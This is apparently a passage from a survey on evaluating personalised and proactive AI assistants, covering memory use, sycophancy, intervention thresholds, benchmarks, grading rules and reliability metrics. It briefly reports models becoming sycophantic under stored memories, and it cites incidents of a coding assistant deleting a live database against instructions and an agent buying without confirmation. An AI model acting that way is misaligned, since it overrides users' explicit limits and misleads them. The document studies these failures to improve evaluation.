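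The model without memory scores highest on OP-Bench because it has no personal information to misuse. A team that relied on this benchmark alone would undervalue memory, which is the opposite mistake to testing only cases where memory helps. The repetition score, which covers about half the questions, also needs careful interpretation because it penalises similar answers, even though a vegetarian should get vegetarian suggestions every time.

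Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested which kind of personal information makes responses worse. They used a factorial design in which 13 models answered with a profile of the user, with retrieved past conversations, with both, or with neither. The table averages the published scores over the 13 models, and higher scores are better.

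| Measure | Neither | Profile | Past conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal references | 100.0 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Including options useful to the user | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Resisting excessive agreement | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

When models had both a profile and past conversations, scores fell by about 46, 42 and 62 points. The profile caused most of the drop, and adding past conversations made little further difference. However, the profile was attached to the user's question, which may have made the models more likely to mention it. Results also varied widely between models. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3 for avoiding irrelevant references and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0.

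The second measure tests for narrowing, where personalisation hides options the user would have found useful. Wang and colleagues pooled all the models' answers to 100 requests for advice, marked which options would help each of 50 invented users, and counted how many of the helpful options each answer included. This can detect, for example, an assistant that suggests fewer careers to older users. But it also penalises a short answer that gives only the three best options, which many people would prefer to a list of fifteen.

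Asking a model to consider first whether it needed the personal information mostly eliminated the irrelevant references. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding them rose from 15.6 to 91.0 with both kinds of information, but its score for including useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9. A grader that checks only for unnecessary mentions of the user would therefore make the problem look nearly solved.

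### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. Memory can cause it even when the user expresses no opinion in the current conversation. For example, when a user asks neutrally whether the Great Wall is visible from space, a model may wrongly say yes because it remembers the user once saying that their school taught them so. When Xiang and colleagues put misleading memories of this kind before factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found a similar rise in sycophancy across several memory systems, from 19.3% without memory to between 37.5% and 44.9% with it.

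The effect of personal information also depends on the assistant's role. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models a description of the user's background and personality. An LLM judge then compared each personalised answer with a generic one, so a score of 50% means no difference.

- When models gave personal advice, the personalised answer was the one that accepted the user's framing of the problem more in only 26.8% of comparisons. Personalised advice challenged users more.
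- When models judged whether users had behaved badly, personalisation made no consistent difference to framing (50.9%) or to the assignment of blame (50.3%).
- When models defended a position in a debate, the personalised answer was more open to the user's view in 70.4% of comparisons.

Personalised answers were warmer in both advice and moral judgement, so a grader that treats warmth as agreement would have missed the difference. In longer debates with one model, arguments based on the user's personal experience made it abandon its position significantly more often, but information about the user did not. The three settings used different questions as well as different roles, so the role may not explain the whole pattern.

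These results look milder than those of Wang and colleagues, probably because Kelley and Riedl chose personality traits and backgrounds at random, whereas Wang and colleagues' profiles included the user's preferences. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides.

That reversal makes a good test for any assistant. The evaluator stores one opinion for a user, stores the opposite opinion for an otherwise identical user, and asks the same factual question for both. The tone and examples may differ between the answers, but the substance should not. The suite should include advice, moral judgement and debate, since a result from one may not hold for the others.

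### Reporting under-use and over-use separately

For each case, the grader needs a list of the stored facts the answer should use. It can then check, as in the judging procedure of *SaliMory* (2026), whether the answer used stored information, whether it used it well, and whether it missed anything relevant. An answer can use a fact without stating it, for example by suggesting a casual restaurant to a user who likes them. People should write or check this list, since models label far more facts as relevant than people do. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) goes further by learning from users' own choices between answers. Unwanted interruptions need a separate score because they also depend on timing.

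Suppose a hypothetical suite has 200 cases. The assistant needs a stored fact in 100 of them and should leave the fact out in the other 100. Every answer is otherwise correct.

| Result | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Needed fact not retrieved | 22 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Needed fact retrieved but ignored | 8 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| **Under-use** | **30%** | **10%** |
| **Over-use** | **10%** | **30%** |
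| Correct over all 200 cases | 80% | 80% |

The new version uses personal facts where they belong 90% of the time, up from 70%, but also uses them where they don't belong 30% of the time, up from 10%. The average is the same for both versions. Lu and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first. This identifies assistants that always or never use memory, since both score zero, but it gives both versions here 60 points (70 − 10 and 90 − 30).

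The average also depends on the mix of cases. If 160 of the 200 cases needed a stored fact, the same error rates would give the old version 74% and the new one 86%. With 40 such cases, the old version would score 86% and the new one 74%. A team could therefore make either version look better by changing the mix.

Neither rate shows how serious the errors are. Missing the fact about the stairs could ruin Ruth's weekend, while an unnecessary mention of her father in an answer about clarinets is only irritating. Mentioning his health in an email to her head teacher would be much worse. The team should list serious errors of both kinds individually and decide before the test how large an increase in either rate it will accept. If the team allows over-use to rise by no more than two points, the new version fails, however much better it has become at finding what Ruth needs.

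## Scoring proactive help

On the Thursday before Ruth's trip to Edinburgh, the rail company cancels her Sunday train and emails her. She is teaching and has not asked the assistant for anything, but it can read the email. It has four choices:

- stay silent and let her find the email;
- ask whether she wants another train;
- suggest a particular train that reaches Leeds by 5.30 pm, and wait for her approval;
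- act, by booking that train and telling her afterwards.

If Ruth still needs a train, booking one for her saves her the most effort. If she has already rebooked, it leaves her with two tickets, and even asking her would interrupt a piano lesson needlessly. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists false alarms, interruption, manipulation, loss of privacy and irreversible actions among the possible harms of unrequested help. It also notes that proactive service does not simply mean acting more often. A grader therefore has to score the decision to step in separately from the quality of the help.

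### Why silence needs its own test cases

If every scenario in a test suite calls for help, the suite would reward an assistant for always offering it, just as one-sided memory tests reward an assistant for using every stored fact. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on events from computer use, some of which called for no help. GPT-4o-mini intervened every time it should have, but only 35% of its interventions were appropriate.

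Assistants can also become too quiet. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) tested assistants that watch live video and speak when something needs attention. Of two models trained for this, MMDuet2 missed 79% of the periods in which it should have warned of an accident, and JoyVL missed all of them.

*Omni-Life* (2026) tests for both missed and unwanted help. It has 290 videos in which the assistant should speak at some point and 110 in which it should stay silent. It also counts unwanted responses per minute of the time when the assistant should be silent, including those stretches of the 290 videos. A session that crashes earns no credit for silence. Builders can easily forget this rule, but it is needed because a crashed assistant and one that correctly stays silent both leave an empty transcript.

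An evaluation needs separate test cases for when a user declines help, because an assistant may time its first offer well and then keep repeating it. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026) scores restraint after a refusal separately from restraint when nobody needs help.

A test should also include a realistic share of quiet moments. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, divided into 28,528 events. About a quarter of the events involved a language model, and the researchers treated these as the moments when the user needed help. The students turned to language models in bursts with long gaps between them. When the researchers had a model decide when a user would turn to one, it spread the occasions much more evenly. An invented working day may therefore lack the long quiet stretches in which an overeager assistant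 interrupts most. Real logs have a weakness too, because a student who asks a chatbot a question has shown a need for help but might still have resented a pop-up a minute earlier.

### A rule for intervening

The penalty for a false alarm, F, and the penalty for missing a need, M, determine when an assistant should step in. Let p be the chance that the user wants help now. Correct decisions carry no penalty.

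- If the assistant intervenes, it pays F only when the user doesn't want help, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
- If it stays silent, it pays M only when the user does want help, so the expected cost is p × M.

Intervening is the better choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the assistant should step in when help is more likely wanted than not. Suppose that a needless message during a lesson does Ruth 1 unit of harm and that not hearing about the cancelled train does her 20. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 5%, so the assistant should tell her even though she has probably seen the email. If the message is a tip about a café in Edinburgh, and missing it would do her only half a unit of harm, the threshold rises to 1/1.5, or 67%, so the same assistant can reasonably be more reserved about cafés than about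 trains.

Fu and colleagues presented a fuller version of the rule at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They separate the chance that the user needs help (p_need) from the chance that the user would accept it (p_accept). In their version, silence is costly only if the user both needs the help and would accept it, so its expected cost is p_accept × p_need × M. The assistant intervenes when

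p_accept ≥ F / (F + p_need × M).

When the need is certain, this reduces to the simple rule. If a miss counts as twice as bad as a false alarm, the required chance of acceptance is 33% when the need is certain, 50% when it is as likely as not, and 83% when its chance is only one in ten. The PRISM system quickly estimates the chances of need and acceptance, and reasons at length only when the estimate is close to the threshold, which happened in about 11% of cases.

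On ProactiveBench, the set of computer events used to test GPT-4o-mini, PRISM detected 98.9% of the cases where users needed help, and 77.1% of its interventions were appropriate. The figures for DeepSeek-R1, the much larger model used to train PRISM, were 98.1% and 72.4%. When PRISM's interventions depended only on the chance that the user would accept help, and not on the chance that they needed it, the share that were appropriate fell to 46.2%. Fu and colleagues explain that users often accept a helpful suggestion even when it comes at a bad time.

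The rule works only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that users accept about 70% of the offers that the assistant gives a 70% chance of being accepted. With a model's raw estimates, a threshold calculated from the costs alone caught only 38.5% of needs and did much worse than a fixed threshold. Fu and colleagues blame poor calibration, but an error in the formula may have contributed. Their appendix gives the threshold with p_need × M in the numerator, which would make the assistant quieter as the need grows, and they state in a footnote that their reported results use this form. In another test, their system did respond to the costs in the right direction. When they raised the cost of a false alarm from 0.25 to 1.2 times the cost of a miss, the system intervened more selectively and caught 89.6% of needs instead of all of them. Anyone implementing the rule should use the version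 derived here and check that a higher cost of missing a need makes the assistant speak more.

### Comparing two versions

An evaluator can use the same two penalties to compare two versions of an assistant. Suppose a suite contains 1,000 moments, of which 100 warrant help. Version A intervenes 150 times and is right 80 times. Version B intervenes 90 times and is right 70 times.

Precision is the share of interventions that were right, and recall is the share of needs that the assistant caught. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

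| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right interventions | 80 | 70 |
| False alarms | 70 | 20 |
| Missed needs | 20 | 30 |
| Precision | 53.3% | 77.8% |
| Recall | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy over all moments | 91% | 95% |

Accuracy is nearly useless here, because an assistant that never speaks would score 90%. F1 favours B, but it doesn't reflect how much worse one kind of mistake may be than the other. Total harm does reflect this. If each false alarm does harm F and each missed need does harm M, the total is 70F + 20M for A and 20F + 30M for B. B makes 50 fewer false alarms but misses 10 more needs, so the two versions do equal harm when 50F = 10M, which means a miss is five times as harmful as a false alarm.

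| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Version A | Version B | An assistant that never speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 130 | 110 | 300 |
| 5 | 170 | 170 | 500 |
| 10 | 270 | 320 | 1,000 |

B is better than A unless a miss is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold rule gives the same result. A intervenes 60 more times than B and is right 10 more times, so its extra interventions are right one time in six. When the penalty for a miss (M) is five times the penalty for a false alarm (F), the threshold F / (F + M) is also one in six.

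A team that cannot agree on how to weigh false alarms against missed help can publish this break-even ratio and let readers judge which side of it their own users fall on. It can also limit the rate of false alarms and compare how much each version catches within that limit. *PROVIA* (2026), which detects mistakes in videos of people doing practical tasks, takes this second approach. It set each detector's threshold on separate validation data to allow 0.1, 0.5 or 1 false alarm per minute of correct work, then compared how many mistakes the detectors found.

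Precision depends on the mix of cases, as the averages in the memory tests do. If 500 of the 1,000 moments called for help, and A caught needs and interrupted quiet moments at the same rates, its precision would be 91% instead of 53%. A suite with equal numbers of both cases is convenient for finding faults, but evaluators have to reweight the results to the real mix before estimating how often the assistant will interrupt unnecessarily.

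### Choosing between asking and acting

The two-cost rule treats all interventions alike, but a mistaken booking does more harm than a needless question. A simple extension assigns a cost Q to every question, whether or not there is a need, and a cost W to every wrong action. If the user's answer always lets the assistant get the job right, asking is better than silence when p is above Q / M, and acting is better than asking when p is above 1 − Q / W.

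Suppose the penalty is 1 point for a question, 5 for a miss and 20 for a wrong, non-refundable booking. The assistant should stay silent when the chance that Ruth wants the booking is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 95%, and book without asking only above 95%. If she could cancel for free and the penalty for a wrong booking were only 2 points, the assistant should book without asking from 50% upwards. A suggestion falls between a question and an action, since Ruth has to read it but can approve it with one word.

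Questions also differ in how much work they create for the user. Ruth can answer "Shall I book the 2.15?" in a second, but "What are your requirements for the journey?" makes her do the assistant's job. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) therefore limits how much of the user's attention agents can use. It compares them both at equal numbers of questions and at equal burden on the user, as judged by people.

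### Finding needs before the user states them

Some proactive help involves working out what a user's request leaves out. *π-Bench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this over long stretches of office work. A language model plays five users (a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier), and each works through 20 tasks in a shared set of files. The 100 tasks contain 524 hidden goals, some of which an assistant can learn from earlier sessions, such as a naming convention for files.

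For each hidden goal, the assistant meets it unprompted, asks a question that brings it out, or does neither, in which case the simulated user states it. The proactivity score is the share of goals that the assistant meets unprompted or brings out by asking. If a task has five hidden goals, and the assistant meets two unprompted and brings out one by asking, it scores 60%. A separate completion score is the share of checklist items that the finished work satisfies. A passive assistant can still do well on completion, because the user eventually states the goals it missed.

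Models with similar completion scores can differ widely in proactivity. Kimi K2.5 satisfied 61.6% of the checklist and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60.0%, but their proactivity scores were 43.1% and 57.1%. On legal work handed over from one person to another, models satisfied 84.1% of the checklist on average but scored 38.1% on proactivity. They drafted the documents but left the user to point out missing materials and follow-up work. Removing the related earlier sessions lowered proactivity by 9.5 points and completion by 2.5, so a completion score alone would barely reflect the loss of a user's history.

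The proactivity score gives an assistant as much credit for asking about a hidden goal as for meeting it unprompted. It deducts nothing for questions that touch no hidden goal, so an assistant could raise its score by asking more questions. A team that copies the design should report the three states separately and count the unnecessary questions. GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score (67.0%), but it also played the users and graded the open-ended items. Audits by experts and other models disagreed with fewer than 4% of its judgements.

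*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests for a similar skill in ordinary conversation. In one example, a user has finished preparing for an event and signs off by mentioning that they will load the car after work tomorrow. One reply only wishes them a safe drive. Another uses what they said to add something useful, advising them to pack in reverse order so that the things they need first come out first.

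The benchmark has 198 dialogues with 624 trigger points, the turns at which a judge scores the reply. Harfi and colleagues kept information apart so that nobody could fit the test to the answer:

1. A planner model decides which details the user will reveal and writes the pass criteria before the assistant replies. It doesn't see the instructions for the user's style of writing.
2. A second model turns the plan into natural messages in that style.
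3. The assistant sees only the conversation.
4. The judge sees the conversation, the criteria and the reply, but no description of the user.

The trigger points test three skills: inferring a need from one detail, inferring one from several details together, and adding something useful after the user has signalled that the task is finished. Across 16 models, scores on the first two closely tracked six standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86. The correlation for the third was only 0.51, though with so few models this estimate is uncertain (95% interval 0.29 to 0.71). GPT-5.5 did best on the third skill but passed just 37.2% of the trigger points. Kimi K2.6 passed 7.4%, although it was close to GPT-5.5 on several coding and maths tests. A developer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will be better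 at adding something useful once the task seems finished.

The size of GPT-5.5's lead is less certain because it varied with the judge. GPT-5.4 wrote the criteria and judged the replies, and its scores put GPT-5.5 ahead of the next model by 25.5 points on the third skill. The lead was 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6.

People seem to like this kind of help. When the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the criteria for the third skill, raters preferred the resulting replies to its normal ones in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties. But the raters were reading other people's conversations, and a tip that is pleasant once may become tiresome if it comes at the end of every task. A model can't earn credit at any trigger point by simply saying goodbye. Harfi and colleagues write that the aim should be to learn when initiative is welcome, not to make models as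 proactive as possible.

### Offering help at the right moment

When the user has made no request, timing matters more, and a test needs a user who is busy with something. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a user in its benchmark, Pare-Bench. The 143 tasks take place in simulated phone apps, each of which is a finite state machine, meaning a set of screens with fixed ways of moving between them. To send a message, the simulated user has to open the app, find the conversation and type, while the assistant can send one directly. In each turn, the user acts first, then the assistant inspects the apps without changing anything and either waits or proposes a task. If the user accepts, the assistant carries it out.

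The paper reports how often the assistant achieved the user's goal, the share of turns in which it made a proposal, and the share of proposals the user accepted.

| Assistant | Goals achieved | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 14.2% | 17.6% |

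Nathani and colleagues treat a low proposal rate as good, which makes sense only when comparing assistants that achieve similar results. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, for example, achieved about the same number of goals, but Gemini made 50% more proposals. Gemma made few proposals, but most were useless, so its low rate was not a sign of good performance.

Besides accepting or rejecting a proposal, the simulated user can ignore it and look for more information, which helps to diagnose bad timing. For example, the user might open an email after the assistant has offered to schedule the meeting mentioned in it. The offer may be right, but the user cannot tell yet, and might have accepted immediately if the assistant had waited until they had read the email. The simulated user ignored 17.8% of Claude's proposals and 74.7% of Gemma's to look for more information.

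The choice of simulated user also changes the result. On 50 of the tasks, the simulated user accepted about 80% of Claude's proposals when GPT-5-mini or a small Qwen model played the user, and 49.5% when Claude played it. Claude had the highest acceptance rate with every simulated user, but on goals achieved, Gemini 3 Flash was 10.5 points behind Claude with GPT-5-mini as the user and 8 points ahead with Qwen. Nathani and colleagues' report that the order of the assistants stayed the same is therefore only roughly true.

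*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes cases in which the assistant should do nothing. The assistant operates an emulated Android phone with 23 apps and can read a log of the user's past actions, but not the profile that describes the user's habits. The benchmark has 42 ordinary, 86 personalised and 64 proactive tasks. In a proactive task, the assistant receives only the time, the place and the state of the phone. When the user arrives at the office in the morning, for example, it can order coffee, ask first or do nothing. Each situation is run for four users with different routines, so an assistant cannot succeed by learning to order coffee every morning.

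One evaluation scores proactive help with three rates: how often the assistant acts when the user's routine calls for it, stays silent when it doesn't, and stops after a refusal. Qwen3.5-397B correctly stayed silent in 73.7% of cases and stopped in 75.0%, but acted in only 31.8% of the cases that called for action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted in 70.8% of those cases. Their overall success rates on the proactive tasks work out at 62.5% and 68.8% respectively, so reporting only the overall rate would obscure the large difference in how often they act when needed.

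Claude failed 20 of the 64 tasks. In 12 of those failures (60%) it intervened when nobody needed it to, and in 4 (20%) it missed an opportunity to help. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents are more prone to do too much than too little, but these counts are small, and they also depend on how many tasks required no intervention.

### Questions that pay off later

A question can be worth asking even if the present task doesn't need the answer. If the assistant learns in February that Ruth avoids loud, crowded events, it can decline such an invitation for her in May when she is offline. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a way of asking as the expected benefit in later tasks minus the burden of the questions. Choosing what to ask is difficult because the assistant doesn't know what information it is missing or which tasks will come.

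ATRBench tests whether an assistant learns a user's standing rules before it has to act on them alone. Its 20 invented users have 284 rules between them and never volunteer them. The assistant first helps each user with about 28 everyday tasks and may ask about anything. It then faces about 14 later tasks without the user, each of which depends on one rule. Code checks the assistant's first relevant decision, because the user isn't there to correct a mistake.

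Eight models completed 15.0% to 23.7% of the later tasks with no special instructions, and 82.5% to 96.7% when the researchers told them the relevant rule. The models could follow the rules but had not discovered them. Telling them that reusable preferences might be worth asking about made little difference, and most still asked almost nothing. When the prompt required a question about reusable preferences in every session, seven of the eight complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions revealed a rule. After about 28 questions, a typical model had learned roughly two of the user's 14 rules.

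Asking more questions is therefore a poor remedy by itself. If only one question in ten or one in seventeen turns up a useful rule, that rule has to be worth the burden of ten to seventeen questions. The main score leaves this burden out, though the researchers report the number of questions beside it. A team that tracks only success on later tasks could reward an assistant that asks its users too many questions, and Wu and colleagues warn that such a system might ask intrusive questions or keep more personal information than people expect.

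The hit rate is also low because the researchers generated the everyday tasks without reference to the rules, so an assistant often had few clues about which question would matter. A real user's tasks may offer better clues, since somebody who books trains every month will probably book another.

### Whose costs count

The threshold should be calculated from the harm to the people whom the assistant helps or disturbs. A developer may gain from frequent interventions because they increase use of the product, but that doesn't benefit Ruth. In a group chat, a message that helps one person takes up everybody's attention. If a miss does 5 units of harm to that person and a needless message does 1 unit to each of ten members, counting all ten raises the threshold from 17% to 67%. *ProACT* (2026), which tests an assistant for group work, separately checks that the assistant doesn't disrupt a useful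 discussion, take sides too early or dominate the group.

Fu and colleagues point out that missing a need does more harm as a deadline approaches, while a false alarm does less harm once the user is visibly stuck. Their formula assumes fixed values for these harms, so an evaluator who uses it should set them separately for different kinds of situation.

The simplest way to estimate the ratio is to ask users how many unwanted offers they would tolerate for each one they need. At the threshold, the two expected losses are equal, so M / F equals (1 − p) / p, which is the number of wrong offers for each right one. A user who would tolerate three has a ratio of 3 and should prefer version B, while one who would tolerate eight should prefer version A. The question has to name the kind of help, because users will answer differently for a cancelled train than for a café.

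Records of which offers users accept and dismiss can improve the estimate of p. If users accept only 10% of the offers to which the assistant gave a 30% chance, it is overconfident and will interrupt too often. But acceptance is an unreliable sign of whether the help was good.

People may dismiss an offer of help only because of its timing. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten people who tried an AI helper in a game complained about its interruptions, but they rarely objected to what it told them, and several liked the same explanations when they had asked for them. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed programmers for five days and recorded 229 interventions. The programmers dismissed 62% and took up 31% of the 39 offers the assistant made just after they had declined one of its edits. Scoring every dismissal as "not needed" could therefore train an assistant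 to withhold help that people would want at another time.

People can also reject help because they don't know they need it. Ruth might dismiss a warning about her discount card because she believes it is still valid. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) argues that proactive help matters most in such cases, but warns that raising possibilities people didn't ask about can overwhelm or mislead them.

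The opposite error is to treat acceptance as success. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that some users approve whatever the assistant proposes without checking it. Even when a user has good reason to accept a proposal, the assistant may still fail to carry it out. In Pare-Bench, the simulated user accepted 63.7% of the proposals from the small model Qwen 3 4B, but the model achieved only 18.5% of the goals.

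The largest gap in the records is missed needs, because the records cover only the offers the assistant made. An assistant can therefore raise its acceptance rate by offering help only when the answer is obvious. To find missed needs, a team can sample moments when the assistant stayed silent and ask users soon afterwards whether they would have wanted help. For offers the assistant did make, the team can also ask users why they accepted or dismissed them. *HALO* (2026) collects such explanations from people for individual responses, and they let a developer distinguish an offer that came too early from one that lacked information or went too far.

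## Checking that the job was done, and done reliably

Suppose Ruth approves the train the assistant suggested, and the assistant replies that it has booked her a seat. Under outcome grading, the evaluator checks the rail company's records instead of relying on the assistant's reply. One assistant may search by arrival time and another read the whole timetable, but both should pass if Ruth ends up with a valid ticket for a suitable train. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not foresee.

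### What an outcome check can miss

The check also has to cover things that should have stayed the same. Code that only checks for a booking on a suitable Sunday train will pass an assistant that booked two. Yao and colleagues avoid this in τ-bench by comparing the whole final database with the correct one, so an extra booking fails the trial.

Even that check can miss harm done along the way, such as processing a return the customer never confirmed or emailing Ruth's father without her permission. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two real incidents. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

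Evaluators therefore have to grade the assistant's steps when they involve permissions, side effects or spending. They can usually do this with a short list of events that must or must not happen, and let the assistant choose its other steps. For Ruth, the list might require her approval before any payment and forbid messages to other people. Code can check most of this in the log of tool calls.

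### The right tool with the wrong argument

A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as the date, the destination and the type of fare. If the assistant books Ruth's trip to Edinburgh with her expiring discount card, the call succeeds and she gets a ticket, but it is the wrong one for her.

*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested whether models can fill in tool-call arguments that the user leaves out. In one example, a user who has chosen a cheap restaurant, a free attraction and a compact car asks for a flight. The history contains no flights, so the assistant has to infer that the user wants economy class. The benchmark has 4,695 requests, in which the missing value appears in the history repeatedly (recall), once (induction) or never (transfer).

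Five models given the full history and a request that stated none of the arguments averaged F1 scores of 49.2 for recall, 39.2 for induction and 17.5 for transfer. The researchers' memory method raised these to 77.6, 71.7 and 32.3. The method keeps a short written hypothesis about the user's preference and checks it against past behaviour before saving it. In the transfer cases, when requests stated some of the arguments, the method scored 77.9 on the stated arguments and 30.4 on the unstated ones. Grading stated and unstated arguments together will make an assistant look better at personalisation than it is.

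In transfer cases, the answer key assumes that a preference carries over from one kind of purchase to another. But someone who eats cheaply may be saving up for a better seat, so a wrong answer in these cases is weaker evidence against the assistant than a wrong answer about a value the user has chosen many times.

*UserToolBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the strictness of the check matters. It uses 10 user profiles built from real interaction records, but the assistant sees only the history. Exact grading requires the assistant to use the same tools as a reference solution, in the same order and with the same important arguments. Relaxed grading accepts any valid way of completing the task that respects the constraints made clear in the history.

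| Model | Exact | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.4% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 67.7% |

GLM-5 ranks first under exact grading and DeepSeek V4 Pro under relaxed grading, while GPT-5.4 moves from sixth of nine models to third. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that most tasks have only one reference solution, so exact grading can reject good alternatives. Their audit classed nearly all the mismatches as major errors but found a breach of the user's constraints in only 41% to 54% of failures. A low exact score therefore partly measures departure from the reference solution. A fairer check lists the acceptable values for each argument that matters to the user and requires a set order of steps only where one depends on another.

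### Rules for combining grades

Most scenarios have several criteria, and the rule for combining them can decide which version of the assistant scores higher. Suppose two versions each attempt Ruth's Edinburgh trip ten times. The five hard criteria cover the outward train, the return train, the fare, the rooms and their price.

Version A uses the expired card in every trial but does everything else right. Version B meets all five criteria in five trials. In the other five, it buys the outward ticket at the right fare and then stops, which meets two criteria. In one of the trials where it meets all five, B pays for two non-refundable rooms before finding out how many Ruth needs, and happens to guess right.

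| Rule | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit, all criteria equal | 80% | 70% |
| Partial credit, fare worth 40% and the others 15% each | 60% | 77.5% |
| Pass if the trial meets at least four criteria | 100% | 50% |
| Pass if the trial meets all five criteria | 0% | 50% |
| Pass if it meets all five and does nothing forbidden | 0% | 40% |

A wins under two of these rules and B under three. With partial credit, the result depends on the weights. If the other four criteria share the remaining marks equally, A scores higher only if the fare counts for less than about 27% of the marks.

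The all-must-pass rate, with forbidden actions counted as failures, is a better headline figure than partial credit. With A, Ruth would have to buy another ticket, and half a trip may be worse for her than none if she thinks it is complete. Partial credit helps to explain the headline figure, and it is useful to developers, who can see from A's 80% that a single repeated fault keeps it from a perfect score. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because an agent that completes most of a task is better than one that fails immediately.

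*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) scores the same runs both by weighted partial credit and by the share of tasks in which the model met every criterion. Its 184 tasks take place on the simulated computer of Michael Scott, a character from the television comedy *The Office*, whose bank, email, travel and other records are spread over 17 web apps. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 81.8% with partial credit but met every criterion in only 55.4% of tasks. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had similar partial-credit scores, 48.8% and 42.5%, but GPT-5.4 mini fully completed 19.0% of tasks, two and a half times Qwen's 7.6%. The six models tested rank in the same order under both rules, but someone choosing between these two for real errands would want to know about the larger gap in completed tasks.

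Serious violations need a rule of their own. *ClawTrack* (2026) multiplies the rest of the score by a safety grade of 0 or 1:

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness).

Robustness here means recovering from tool errors. An agent that scores 0.9 for completion and 0.5 for robustness gets 0.82 overall, or zero if it leaked private information. The zero prevents good work from offsetting a violation within a task, but not across tasks. In a suite of 100 tasks, one zero lowers this agent's average by less than 0.01. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

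### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two metrics describe how an assistant's results vary between trials of the same task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. If each independent trial of a task succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Evaluators calculate these for each task and then average over tasks. They don't know p, so they run n trials, count the c successes, and use the estimates that Yao and colleagues give:

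pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. Suppose three of five trials succeed and k is 2. Five trials make ten possible pairs. Three of those pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 30%, and one contains two failures, so pass@2 is 90%.

Two assistants with the same average pass rate can differ greatly in reliability. For example, an erratic assistant passes every task on 75% of attempts, while a predictable one always passes the same three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest.

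| | Erratic assistant | Predictable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 75% | 75% |
| pass@3 | 98% | 75% |
| pass^3 | 42% | 75% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.25 | 1 |

The last row uses a measure from Rabanser and colleagues, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. It is 1 when each task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when every task succeeds half the time. An assistant that fails everything also scores 1, so the measure means little without the overall success rate. It also needs repeated trials, because a task tried once always scores 1.

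The predictable assistant's failures are usually easier to manage, since developers can warn users about the tasks it can't do and work on those. The erratic one is more useful when users can retry easily and recognise a good result, so pass@k suits jobs such as drafting a poem, where one good version out of three is enough. It is a poor metric for bookings, because three attempts may leave Ruth with three sets of tickets.

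Pass^k also can't be calculated from the average success rate alone. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of trials on τ-bench's shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their measure of reliability also covers how well models handle reworded requests and tool faults, and whether the models' confidence matches their results.

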